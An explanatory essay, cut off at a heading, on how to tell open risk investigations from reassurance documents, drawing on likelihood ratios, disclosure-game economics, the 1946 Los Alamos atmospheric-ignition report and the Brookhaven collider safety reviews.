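# Telling open risk investigations from reassurance documents, from atomic bombs to frontier AI

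## What a risk document can tell its reader

Before a government, laboratory or company puts a hazardous technology to use, it often publishes an assessment of what could go wrong. Physicists have written such assessments for particle colliders, engineers for nuclear reactors and military aircraft, and biologists for genetically modified crops, and AI developers now write them for new models. Many conclude that there is no danger, or that it is small enough to accept. A reader who cannot repeat the work has to decide how much to trust that conclusion, and that depends partly on how the authors reached it.

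A *risk investigation* is an inquiry whose process could have led to a finding of unacceptable danger. A *reassurance document* is written to support a conclusion of safety that its authors, or whoever commissioned them, had settled on before the analysis. The two can be hard to tell apart because both may contain the same tables, references and verdict, and the verdict may be right or wrong in either.

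A safety case or system card can be either an open investigation or a reassurance document. The UK Ministry of Defence, in *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) links the method's growth to disasters from the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 to the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. A system card, which some AI developers call a model card, is published with a model and reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The company that writes the card has usually built the model and hopes to sell it.

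### The likelihood-ratio test

A report that something is safe is evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have read differently if the danger were real. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, illustrated this with a parable in *The Bottom Line* (2007). Two boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. Outward signs, such as a blue stamp, go with diamonds more often than not. The owners bid for the services of a "clever arguer", and the owner of box B wins. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign in B's favour and leaves out every sign in A's. Each sign on the sheet may be genuine, but the conclusion depended on which owner paid more, so it gives a buyer little or no evidence of where the diamond is. A "curious inquirer", who lists the signs on both boxes before writing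 down "85%", would have written a different number if the signs had been different.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 technologies are dangerous, so a reader starts with a 10% chance that any one of them is. An open inquiry reports "safe" for 95% of the 900 safe technologies, which is 855, and mistakenly for 20% of the 100 dangerous ones, which is 20. Of its 875 "safe" reports, 20 are wrong, so a reader who receives one should lower the estimated chance of danger from 10% to about 2.3%. The report's *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the report is if the technology is safe than if it is dangerous. Here it is 95 divided by 20, or 4.75.

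If an author always reports "safe", 100 of 1,000 such reports are wrong. A reader who began with a 10% estimate of the chance of danger still has the same estimate after reading one. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom calls a signal "neutral" when it is equally probable whatever the truth, and proves that only a neutral signal leaves every reader's beliefs unchanged.

Real authors with a settled conclusion are seldom this rigid, since overwhelming evidence might still stop them from reporting "safe". If they report "safe" for 99% of safe technologies and 80% of dangerous ones, that report is about 1.24 times as likely for a safe technology as for a dangerous one, and the chance of danger falls only to about 8%.

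The same test applies to documents whose authors set out to find danger. LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence*, a reference page on a forum about reasoning, defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis, which covers a campaigner's dossier as well as a manufacturer's brochure. If an alarmed author reports "dangerous" for 99% of dangerous technologies and 80% of safe ones, the warning raises a reader's estimate of the probability that a technology is dangerous from 10% to only about 12%.

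| How the author behaves | "Safe" if safe | "Safe" if dangerous | Chance of danger after "safe" | Chance of danger after "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open inquiry | 95% | 20% | 2.3% | 64% |
| Leans toward safety | 99% | 80% | 8.2% | 69% |
| Always reports "safe" | 100% | 100% | 10% | no such report |
| Leans toward danger | 20% | 1% | 0.6% | 12% |
| Always reports "dangerous" | 0% | 0% | no such report | 10% |

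When an author who leans toward safety reports danger, the reader should be slightly more worried than if the open inquiry had reported it. An all-clear from a habitual alarmist is the most reassuring report in the table. Newspaper coverage of the Brookhaven collider in New York State is a real case of suspected alarmism. Gutierrez (2000) complained in *Doomsday Fears at RHIC* that journalists had needlessly frightened the public about implausible catastrophes. If those journalists would have printed much the same story about a harmless machine, their stories would be weak evidence about the collider's safety, even if it had been dangerous.

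The rates are hard to know. Forensic science, which routinely uses likelihood ratios, has the same problem. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (Lund and Iyer, 2022) observes that many texts explain how an expert should work out a ratio, but few explain what a judge or juror should do with it. An author can state how strongly the evidence favours safety, but the reader also needs to know how likely this author was to say so, and the author's word is not enough to establish that. The economist Robin Hanson raised the problem in the first comment on *The Bottom Line*, asking how a reader could tell whether an author had written the conclusion first or last. A reply suggested a record of accuracy, no incentive for bias, and spot checks for one-sided sampling.

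An author's record of accuracy is limited evidence of an open inquiry. In the example above, the author who always reports "safe" is right 900 times in 1,000, while the open inquiry is right 935 times. Where most technologies are safe, an author can earn a good reputation with a fixed conclusion. The open inquiry does worse on the 900 safe technologies because it raises 45 false alarms. Its advantage comes entirely from the 80 dangerous technologies it catches, and such cases may be rare or still in the future.

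### Why a fixed conclusion does not sink the argument

The argument for a document's verdict is separate evidence from the verdict itself, and if the reader can check that argument, its worth does not depend on the author's motives. For example, an engineer paid by a bridge company to defend its bridge may publish the loads, the measured strength of the steel and the calculation that connects them. A second engineer can redo the calculation, and if it is correct, the payment no longer matters to that step of the argument.

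Good arguments are also harder to find for false claims than for true ones. Suppose an author under orders to argue for safety can produce a calculation that survives expert checking in 90% of safe cases but only 10% of dangerous ones. The author's verdict tells the reader nothing, because it would have been "safe" either way. But a calculation that survives lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 1.2%, further than the open inquiry's bare verdict did, and failure to produce one raises it to 50%. All of this depends on experts really checking the calculation. A commenter on *The Bottom Line* noted that even the cleverest arguer cannot sabotage a proof that a machine can verify. For scientific questions, the commenter added, onlookers would also need to verify the experiments, and managing how people interpret them is very hard.

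Yudkowsky, who compared two physics risk reports in 2008, also warned against using an author's motives as an excuse to ignore any unwelcome argument. "My opponent is only arguing cleverly" is itself a clever argument. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), he added that readers who already know their own side's best points have no reason to assume an opponent is leaving out more facts in their favour, so they have to face the facts in front of them. Someone who first learns about a subject from only one side has more reason for caution.

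Checking has a limit, though, because it reaches only what the author chose to show. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* contains a neat example. A coin lands heads either two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports, truthfully, that flips four, six and nine came up heads. What the listener should conclude depends on how the speaker picked those flips:

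- If the speaker chose the three positions before flipping, the chance that the coin favours heads is 8 in 9, or about 89%.
- If the speaker always lists every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance is 1 in 17, or about 6%.
- If the speaker names any three heads whenever there are at least three to name, the chance is about 59%, hardly better than the starting point.

The three flips are true and checkable in every version. A table of passed safety tests poses the same problem for a reader who does not know how many tests the developer ran.

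A reader can therefore judge three separate things about any risk document: whether its conclusion is true, whether its argument is sound, and whether the process behind it could have reached a different conclusion. A document can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. An open inquiry can make an honest error and clear a dangerous technology, as it did 20 times above. An author with orders to reassure can offer a sound argument for a true conclusion, and a later accident-free record can bear out that conclusion without showing that anyone looked for the danger.

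### Learning from an author with a known interest

Economists have worked out when a reader can learn the truth from someone who wants to sell something. In the "persuasion game" that Milgrom analysed, a salesman knows several facts about a product's quality. He may report or conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the law forbids it or because the buyer can test the product. The buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell as much as possible, and can tell when he is concealing something.

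Milgrom proved that in equilibrium the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the purchase, even unfavorable facts. Equilibrium here means that neither side gains by changing course and the buyer's beliefs fit the salesman's actual habits. The salesman could always reveal everything, so whatever he does instead must leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as the full facts would. But the buyer understands the salesman's habits, so the buyer's estimates are correct on average. If the estimates are never too low and are correct on average, they must be correct every time. The buyer assumes that anything left out is the worst it could be, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so a salesman with anything better to report will report it.

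By this reasoning, a regulator could learn a great deal from a company's own risk assessment even if the company has a stake in the conclusion, but only under demanding conditions.

A sceptical reader can draw conclusions from concealment only if it is detectable. Milgrom points out that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he leaves aside the case where nobody can tell how many facts the salesman holds. Outsiders are ordinarily in that position with a technology developer. If they do not know that a test took place, its absence from a report may mean only that nobody ran it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers reviews that outside evaluators carry out inside AI companies, discusses an exit clause that could let the developer block publication of the findings but still require it to disclose that the review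 took place, with its purpose and dates. Outsiders would not learn what the evaluators found, but they would know that the developer had withheld it.

Readers also have limited time. Milgrom shows that when a buyer can take in only some of the facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. An alert buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes that every missing fact is no better than the worst one reported, but he doesn't learn the details. Long technical documents put most readers in this position. Ministry of Defence guidance separates the safety case, which brings together all of a project's safety information, from the safety case report, which summarises its arguments. A reader who sees only a summary depends on someone else's choice of what to include.

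People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), volunteers played a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not seen unless they got repeated feedback, and readers of a report on a rare catastrophe get almost no feedback.

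An organisation may also stay silent for reasons other than bad news. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory that can warn others of a dangerous capability only once it has verifiable evidence of it. The warning prompts others to prepare defences, but it may also reveal the laboratory's progress and lead a competitor to speed up. In the model, more advanced laboratories withhold reports more often because they have more to lose if competitors speed up. This result is theoretical and doesn't draw on data about actual warnings. Still, it makes the inference behind Milgrom's result less certain, because a gap in the record could conceal a hazard, a commercial lead, or both.

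A common remedy is to let opponents argue. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts 1985) tests the conventional belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. It finds that a strategically sophisticated reader who is well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need competition. Competition is not generally enough for a reader who lacks that sophistication or knowledge, but it can make up for some of the lack when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Yudkowsky similarly thought that a pair of opposed arguers is almost as good as one curious inquirer in the two-box auction, but he doubted that this carries over to questions with many sides. In a dispute over a new technology, even a strongly opposed critic may lack access to the developer's data, a further weakness that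 neither model focuses on.

### How conclusions get settled without deceit

The conclusion of a reassurance document can become fixed in more ordinary ways than lying, though lying does happen.

One is the *charge*, the question or instruction that the authors receive. If a ministry asks a committee to explain a technology's safety to the public, the committee has no natural place to write that the technology is unsafe. A committee that must check a design against an existing standard can find that the design fails it, but the check will not cover hazards that the standard omits, however carefully the members work. The result can be what safety engineers call "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues describe as a badly done safety case becoming a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone had already decided.

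The choice of authors can have the same effect. Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* (2000) reported that a panel of particle physicists had examined fears about the Brookhaven collider. Few other people could have done the calculations. But experts in a field tend to share its assumptions and its hopes for a new machine, so an organiser who simply invites the most qualified people may assemble a group that is unlikely to object.

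Sincere prior belief is probably the hardest source of bias to see from inside. The forum post *Against the Bottom Line* defends starting from a conclusion as the normal way to think. On its account, a person reaches a view by intuition, looks for reasoning that supports it, then checks that reasoning and discards what fails. Bias enters at the checking stage, when people stop too early because they like the answer or keep repairing arguments for only one side. This seems to describe most research correctly, and it means an early opinion does not by itself make an inquiry closed. Beliefs can also move part of the way toward what an unbiased analysis would support. A commenter on *The Bottom Line* imagined an author who pencils in 65 where an unbiased analysis would give 45, and ends up at 55 after looking at the evidence.

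If the authors would have reported "safe" whatever they found, their verdict leaves the reader's estimate at 10%, whether they were lying or sincere. The difference matters a great deal for the rest of the document. Liars may have invented the measurements, which would make redoing the calculations useless. Sincere authors who had a narrow task or a strong prior opinion have usually recorded their data faithfully, so another analyst can use it to investigate the question they didn't ask.

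## The Los Alamos study of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

A nuclear bomb setting off an unstoppable reaction in the air or the oceans was probably the first way of accidentally destroying the world that physicists seriously examined, according to Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2002). In August 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued against this possibility in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that had built the first atomic bombs. Some readers now treat the report as a model of scientific candour, partly because Yudkowsky contrasted it in 2008 with a safety review of the Brookhaven collider.

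### The question raised at Berkeley

In July 1942 a small group of theorists met at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Teller, Konopinski and Hans Bethe, an authority on the reactions that power stars, among those present. They discussed a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic explosion would fuse nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller asked whether the same heat could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If that fusion released enough energy to heat the neighbouring air to the same temperature, the reaction might spread around the planet.

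J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of Los Alamos, thought the idea serious enough to travel by train to see his superior, Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports Compton's later recollection that the two men decided they needed further experiments to be sure. But Bethe said in a 1982 interview, quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. A scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory tells a compressed version in which Bethe leaves and comes back an hour later saying "rubbish".

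Teller later gave the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos. In a 1991 interview transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015), Bethe recalled that Konopinski and a colleague wrote "one or two very good papers" that settled it. *The Work of Many Men*, Time's summary of Teller's own history of the project, also credits Konopinski with proving during the war that even a hydrogen bomb could not ignite the air or the ocean. Konopinski and Teller seem to have written a report in 1943, but historians know it mainly from references in other documents.

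Most of what is known about the wartime work therefore comes from the people who did it, speaking years after the bomb had gone off without igniting the atmosphere. They disagree about how sure they were. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain before the first test. Teller, in an interview for Web of Stories, called the wartime estimates very thorough but said they gave an assurance of "one in a million", which later measurements and calculations improved to "one in many trillions". Wiescher and Langanke take a middle position, writing that Bethe's estimates put the bomb's temperature and pressure well short of ignition, but that physicists could not yet call ignition impossible because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

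### Energy gained against energy lost

A nuclear fire can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared those two rates at different temperatures.

For the gain, they concentrated on collisions between nitrogen nuclei, which are the most common nuclei in air and break up more easily than oxygen. The nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they rarely react unless they collide very hard. The most favourable reaction turns two of them into a magnesium nucleus and a fast helium nucleus, and releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The rate of energy gain per nitrogen nucleus is then

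gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, and v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other. The *cross section*, σ, is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, and the angle brackets stand for an average over all the collisions at a given temperature. The half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

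Heated air loses energy through its electrons. Nuclei flying out of a reaction share their energy quickly with other nuclei and more slowly with the much lighter electrons. An electron gives off X-rays when it swerves past a nucleus, and that energy escapes because air is transparent to X-rays. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* also considers a heated region large enough to trap its own radiation, and argues that filling the region with radiation at the necessary temperature would take vastly more energy than the reactions could supply.

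"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calls the ratio of energy loss to energy gain the "safety factor". The calculated value is above 1 at every temperature, which means that the air would cool faster than fusion could heat it. But the factor shrinks as the air gets hotter, because more nuclei collide hard enough to overcome their repulsion. It falls to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. The abstract calls this decline the "only disquieting feature" of the result.

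The margin of 1.6 is less alarming than it would be if it came from best guesses, because the authors had a declared policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever knowledge was uncertain. The clearest example is the cross section. With no measurements available, they used the full geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), as if every pair of nuclei that touched would react. In one version of the calculation they applied this figure even to slow collisions, which ignores the repulsion between nuclei altogether. For comparison, they noted that the measured cross section for neutrons hitting nitrogen peaks at only about an eighth of a barn.

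The energy gain from fusion is proportional to the cross section, so a reader can calculate how much safety margin the assumption adds. For fusion to match the energy losses at the worst temperature, the true cross section would have to be about 3.2 barns, well above the nuclei's geometric size. If it were an eighth of a barn, the safety factor would be about 26.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" treats other unknowns in the same way. It assumes that reaction products leave all their energy where they are produced, although some would carry it away. It also considers whether steam thrown up from the sea could make ignition more likely by adding hydrogen to the air, and finds that the hydrogen reactions could not contribute more than the nitrogen reactions already assumed.

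Ord (2022) explains in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that "conservative" has two opposite meanings in this kind of work. To a scientist it often means assuming that nothing dramatic will happen, while in a safety analysis it means assuming more danger than the best estimate suggests. LA-602 is conservative in the safety sense. According to Ord, so was Teller's first calculation, which made a runaway explosion look possible in 1942 only because its assumptions were so pessimistic. Pessimistic assumptions can produce false alarms, but if a design passes despite them, that is stronger evidence that it is safe.

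The last part of the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* is about whether a bomb could heat enough air. It judges 10 MeV out of reach for any bomb not far larger than those under consideration, because the bomb would have to heat more than 1,000 cubic metres of air. In a region that big, escaping X-rays would also collide with hot electrons and, on average, take energy from them, which would speed up the cooling. It adds that a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb, since less of its energy turns into radiation inside the bomb.

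### The doubts on the last page

*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nitrogen Bombs* concludes only that it is "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to propagate, and that unlimited propagation is even less likely. The paper models the burning as a simple wave, and notes that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep itself going. It adds that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres could be catastrophic worldwide, through the shock to the ground and radioactive contamination of the air. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis.

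The wording has changed in later retellings. Kent correctly quotes the typescript as allowing a "distant probability" of the less simple mode. A commenter in *History is always for someone and for some purpose*, a discussion of Yudkowsky's comparison, quotes the phrase from Yudkowsky's post as "distinct possibility", which means nearly the opposite and makes the authors look much more worried than they were.

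The abstract is also worded more confidently than the last page. To the authors' credit, it discloses the shrinking safety factor, but it omits the less simple mode of burning and the call for further work, and it ends with the claim that energy losses in a large heated region "will make a chain reaction in air impossible". Wiescher and Langanke read the abstract as leaving a potential danger from more powerful bombs, but their quotation stops just before that final claim, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* includes. An official who read only the abstract would have been more reassured than one who read to the end.

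### What later measurements found

The further work took place in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen, oxygen and similar nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, who worked on the measurements, recalled that for security reasons nobody told the team directly what they were for. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the results showed that fusion was less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. A bomb also heats the air to only a few million degrees, where nitrogen nuclei collide with far too little energy to overcome their repulsion. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that ignition would require an ocean with twenty times its actual share of deuterium and a 20-million-megaton explosion. That is 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever detonated, the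 Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961.

So the conclusion of LA-602 was true, and its main numerical assumption erred in the intended direction. But exaggerating a cross section protects only against a wrong value for a reaction the study included, not against the omission of a reaction. Ord's example is the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Los Alamos scientists predicted a yield of 5 megatons because they assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would contribute nothing. It contributed more energy than the form they had counted on, and the explosion was three times as large as predicted.

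Wiescher and Langanke identify an omission in LA-602 too, though a much less dangerous one. Neutrons from nuclear explosions convert nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14, and by the 1960s weapons tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. This reaction could never have ignited anything, but its omission suggests that LA-602 was right to admit, in its closing lines, that its model might be incomplete.

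### A report written after the test

The historian Wellerstein, in *Document list*, dates LA-602 to 16 August 1946, thirteen months after the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945. The report therefore came too late to affect the decision to test, although a popular account quoted in *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition* dates it six months before Trinity, which would make it the study that cleared the test. By August 1946, five atomic explosions were known to have left the atmosphere intact, so admitting a lingering doubt on the last page was much easier than it would have been in June 1945.

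A finding of danger could still have hurt Teller and his coauthors, because much larger bombs were being considered and Teller was the leading advocate of building them. But Teller had already made up his mind. In October 1945 he wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that calculations had shown "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. That may have been a frank admission about the wartime work, or a convenient way to make the next bomb look safe by comparison.

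LA-602 is therefore weaker evidence of an open inquiry than its reputation suggests. If any stage of the work could have ended in "no", it was the checking between 1942 and 1945, and most of the documents that might show how open that checking was are missing. The 1946 report does present an argument that another physicist could test, give its worst number in the abstract, and plainly identify the quantity that had not been measured. These features are still valuable even if at least one author had settled on the answer beforehand.

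People disagree about why the report was so frank. Yudkowsky suggested that secrecy allowed it, since the scientists were writing for other scientists and did not have to worry about the public. A commenter on his post thought it more plausible that they could mention remaining risks because a military project would be funded anyway. The report's date suggests a simpler explanation, that the most frightening test was already over when it was written.

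Secrecy also had drawbacks. Ord points out that no outsider reviewed the wartime calculations, and that scientists who badly wanted the bomb for their country were vulnerable to motivated reasoning. He suggests that the project could have appointed a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead, and a separate group to analyse the problem from scratch. The project could have done both without telling the public anything.

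### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an account of a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*. In it, Compton would have stopped the project if calculations had shown a chance greater than about three in a million that the explosion would vaporise the earth, but the figure came out "slightly less" and the work continued. Later retellings have changed the number. Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure.

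If the story is accurate, Compton had an *acceptance threshold*, a level of risk above which the project would not go ahead. Few risk reviews have one. His was not especially strict. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone who would have been born later.

But nobody has found a calculation that could have produced the figure. Kent notes that LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability of catastrophe and no results from which to derive one. A safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of two energy rates, and it can't be converted into odds without a judgement about how likely the analysis is to be wrong. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe replied that the analysis was definitive and allowed no meaningful statement about probabilities. He said Compton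 had made up the figure "off the top of his head", and he thought it was "far, far too large".

Bethe had been making the same point since the 1970s, when he wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He had been more guarded soon after the war, when Time reported him telling a Senate committee that ignition by atomic bombs "seems extremely unlikely". The later measurements justified some of this growing confidence, but they can't show how confident anyone should have been in 1945.

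Bethe also thought that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Kent doubts this, because Compton apparently never corrected a published story in which he gambled with the survival of humanity. Compton reportedly set the limit on acceptable risk, but Bethe told Horgan that Compton had seen neither Bethe's own calculation nor Konopinski's much better one, the work that was supposed to show whether the bomb met that limit.

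## The safety reviews of the Brookhaven and CERN colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start up the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that it would destroy the Earth. The physicists who examined this fear published their work before the high-energy collisions began, which gave outsiders a chance to find mistakes in time, a chance that nobody outside the bomb project had before the Trinity test.

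The fear that RHIC would produce strangelets, lumps of a new form of matter, grew out of an attempt to calm a fear about black holes. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) recounts that a letter in Scientific American raised the possibility that RHIC would create black holes. The theoretical physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, then mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the machine might produce strangelets. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press took up the story.

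### Black holes, vacuum decay and strangelets

A collision might squeeze so much energy into so small a space that a tiny black hole forms and starts swallowing the matter around it. To see how near RHIC would come to this, Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, used the ratio

k = 2GM / Rc²

where M is the mass equivalent of the collision's energy, R is the radius of the region that holds it, G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. A black hole forms when k reaches 1. The committee deliberately chose a large M and a small R, and gave the result as 10⁻²². Its own values for M and R actually work out at about 3 × 10⁻³³, so it seems to have overstated the danger some 40 billion times. The slip makes no difference to the verdict, but the same figure appears in the revised report of July 2000.

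A bigger weakness was the theory behind the calculation, which assumes that gravity is as weak at tiny distances as at ordinary ones. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's grounds for ruling out black holes at present-day colliders. In some newer theories, space has extra dimensions and gravity becomes much stronger at short range.

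In *vacuum decay*, a collision would knock empty space into a more stable state, and the change would spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had examined this possibility in 1983 using cosmic rays, fast particles from space that sometimes hit each other. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energies had already occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC was due to produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. The ratio of these numbers puts the chance of disaster below 2 × 10⁻³⁶, or below 2 × 10⁻²⁶ after allowing for the rarity of gold nuclei in cosmic rays.

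For years nobody noticed that arguments of this kind ignore a selection effect. However common such disasters are, people can only find themselves in a place that has escaped them, so their own survival is little evidence that such disasters are rare. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a correction that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. Tegmark and Bostrom based their estimate on when planets form. If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed rather late. Even after this correction, they put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

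Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Some theorists suspected that matter containing a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. A lump of such matter is called a strangelet. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a positively charged nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and then absorb another nucleus. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes this process ending with a ball about 100 metres in radius and roughly as heavy as the Earth. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would surround itself with electrons and behave like an unusual atom.

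The Brookhaven committee listed four conditions for a disaster and considered each unlikely. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, the most stable form of these lumps would have to be negatively charged, and a collision would have to be able to make such a lump.

### The survival of the Moon

The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays, and over 5 billion years its surface has undergone about 10²⁸ energetic collisions between iron nuclei. The committee reasoned that if RHIC were going to make even one dangerous strangelet, these collisions should have made about 10¹⁷ of them, and the Moon would have turned into strange matter long ago.

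The Moon is an imperfect comparison because strangelets produced there would move faster. In RHIC, two nuclei meet head-on at equal speeds, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest and settle in the walls of the building. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, only one nucleus is moving, and the debris carries on at close to the speed of light. Dar and colleagues explained that a strangelet travelling that fast would probably shatter against other nuclei before it could stop, so the Moon may have survived because its strangelets were destroyed.

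Dar and colleagues, who worked at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, therefore looked to space, where cosmic rays occasionally collide head-on. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars until it formed new stars, then consume those stars, releasing energy much as a supernova does. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. If strangelets raised that rate by no more than half, the chance of making one in a single RHIC collision had to be below 10⁻¹⁹. Over 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, the chance would be below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million.

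That figure is a *risk bound*, an upper limit on the probability, and the real probability could be zero. Dar and colleagues were less careful about its meaning when they concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". At that upper limit, the risk is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, which over 500 million years adds up to one expected disaster, or a 63% chance that the Earth would be destroyed.

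### What Brookhaven asked for, and what it got

In July 1999 Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to collect in one report "the arguments that address the safety" of every suggested disaster. The physicists could in principle have answered that the arguments were too weak. But in his charge Marburger did not ask whether the collider should run, and he set no level of risk at which it should not.

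Marburger had also already given the public an answer in a press release of 19 July, quoted by Physics World, which said that responsible scientists had found "no chance that any phenomenon produced by RHIC will lead to disaster". In August, Brookhaven National Laboratory (1999) announced in a staff bulletin that the Energy Department had approved the start of operations. The laboratory celebrated the collider's commissioning on 4 October and released the committee's findings two days later. It quoted the committee as seeing "no reason to delay RHIC operation". All four committee members had research grants from the Energy Department, as many American particle physicists do.

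By then a finding of danger would have embarrassed many people, but it could still have stopped the experiments. In its July announcement, the laboratory had promised the report "well before RHIC produces the high-energy collisions" that a disaster would require, and it kept that promise.

In the first version of the report, the committee promised to consider the strangelet scenario carefully "even though we are certain that it will not occur". It then worked through four variants of the Moon argument, taking into account that most strangelets made on the Moon would shatter. Each variant used a different assumption about which natural collisions resemble those in RHIC. The bounds in the table cover ten years of running. Kent derived the bounds for the first version of the report from the committee's strangelet counts, and the committee published the revised bounds itself.

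| Collisions counted on the Moon | Surviving strangelets expected on the Moon for each one made at RHIC | Bound from first version | Revised bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 5 billion | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | 0.1 | none | none |

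The last row matches RHIC most closely, and it gives no protection. The committee published that result but put most weight on the first row, because it had theoretical reasons to think that strangelets were more likely at lower energies and that iron was almost as good a test as gold. It wrote that the second and third rows still left "a comfortable margin of error".

Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, pointed out that a factor of 10,000 on the Moon rules out only a risk greater than about 1 in 10,000 at RHIC. No sane person would call such a chance of destroying the Earth comfortable. The published version of Kent's paper gave the figure as 1 in 5,000, a transcription error that he corrected in 2015.

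The committee had not printed any probability beside its remark, and Kent suggested how it might have missed the implication. Let p be the chance that RHIC makes a dangerous strangelet. On the assumptions of the second row, the Moon should have received 10,000p of them, and its chance of surviving is

e^(−10,000p)

If p were close to 1, the Moon's survival would be practically impossible, so the fact that it survived looks very reassuring. If p were 1 in 1,000, the Moon would still have had only about 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving. But if p were 1 in 10,000, it would have had a 37% chance. The Moon's survival is therefore strong evidence against a likely catastrophe but almost no evidence against an unlikely one, which was the only kind anyone seriously feared.

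### The revision

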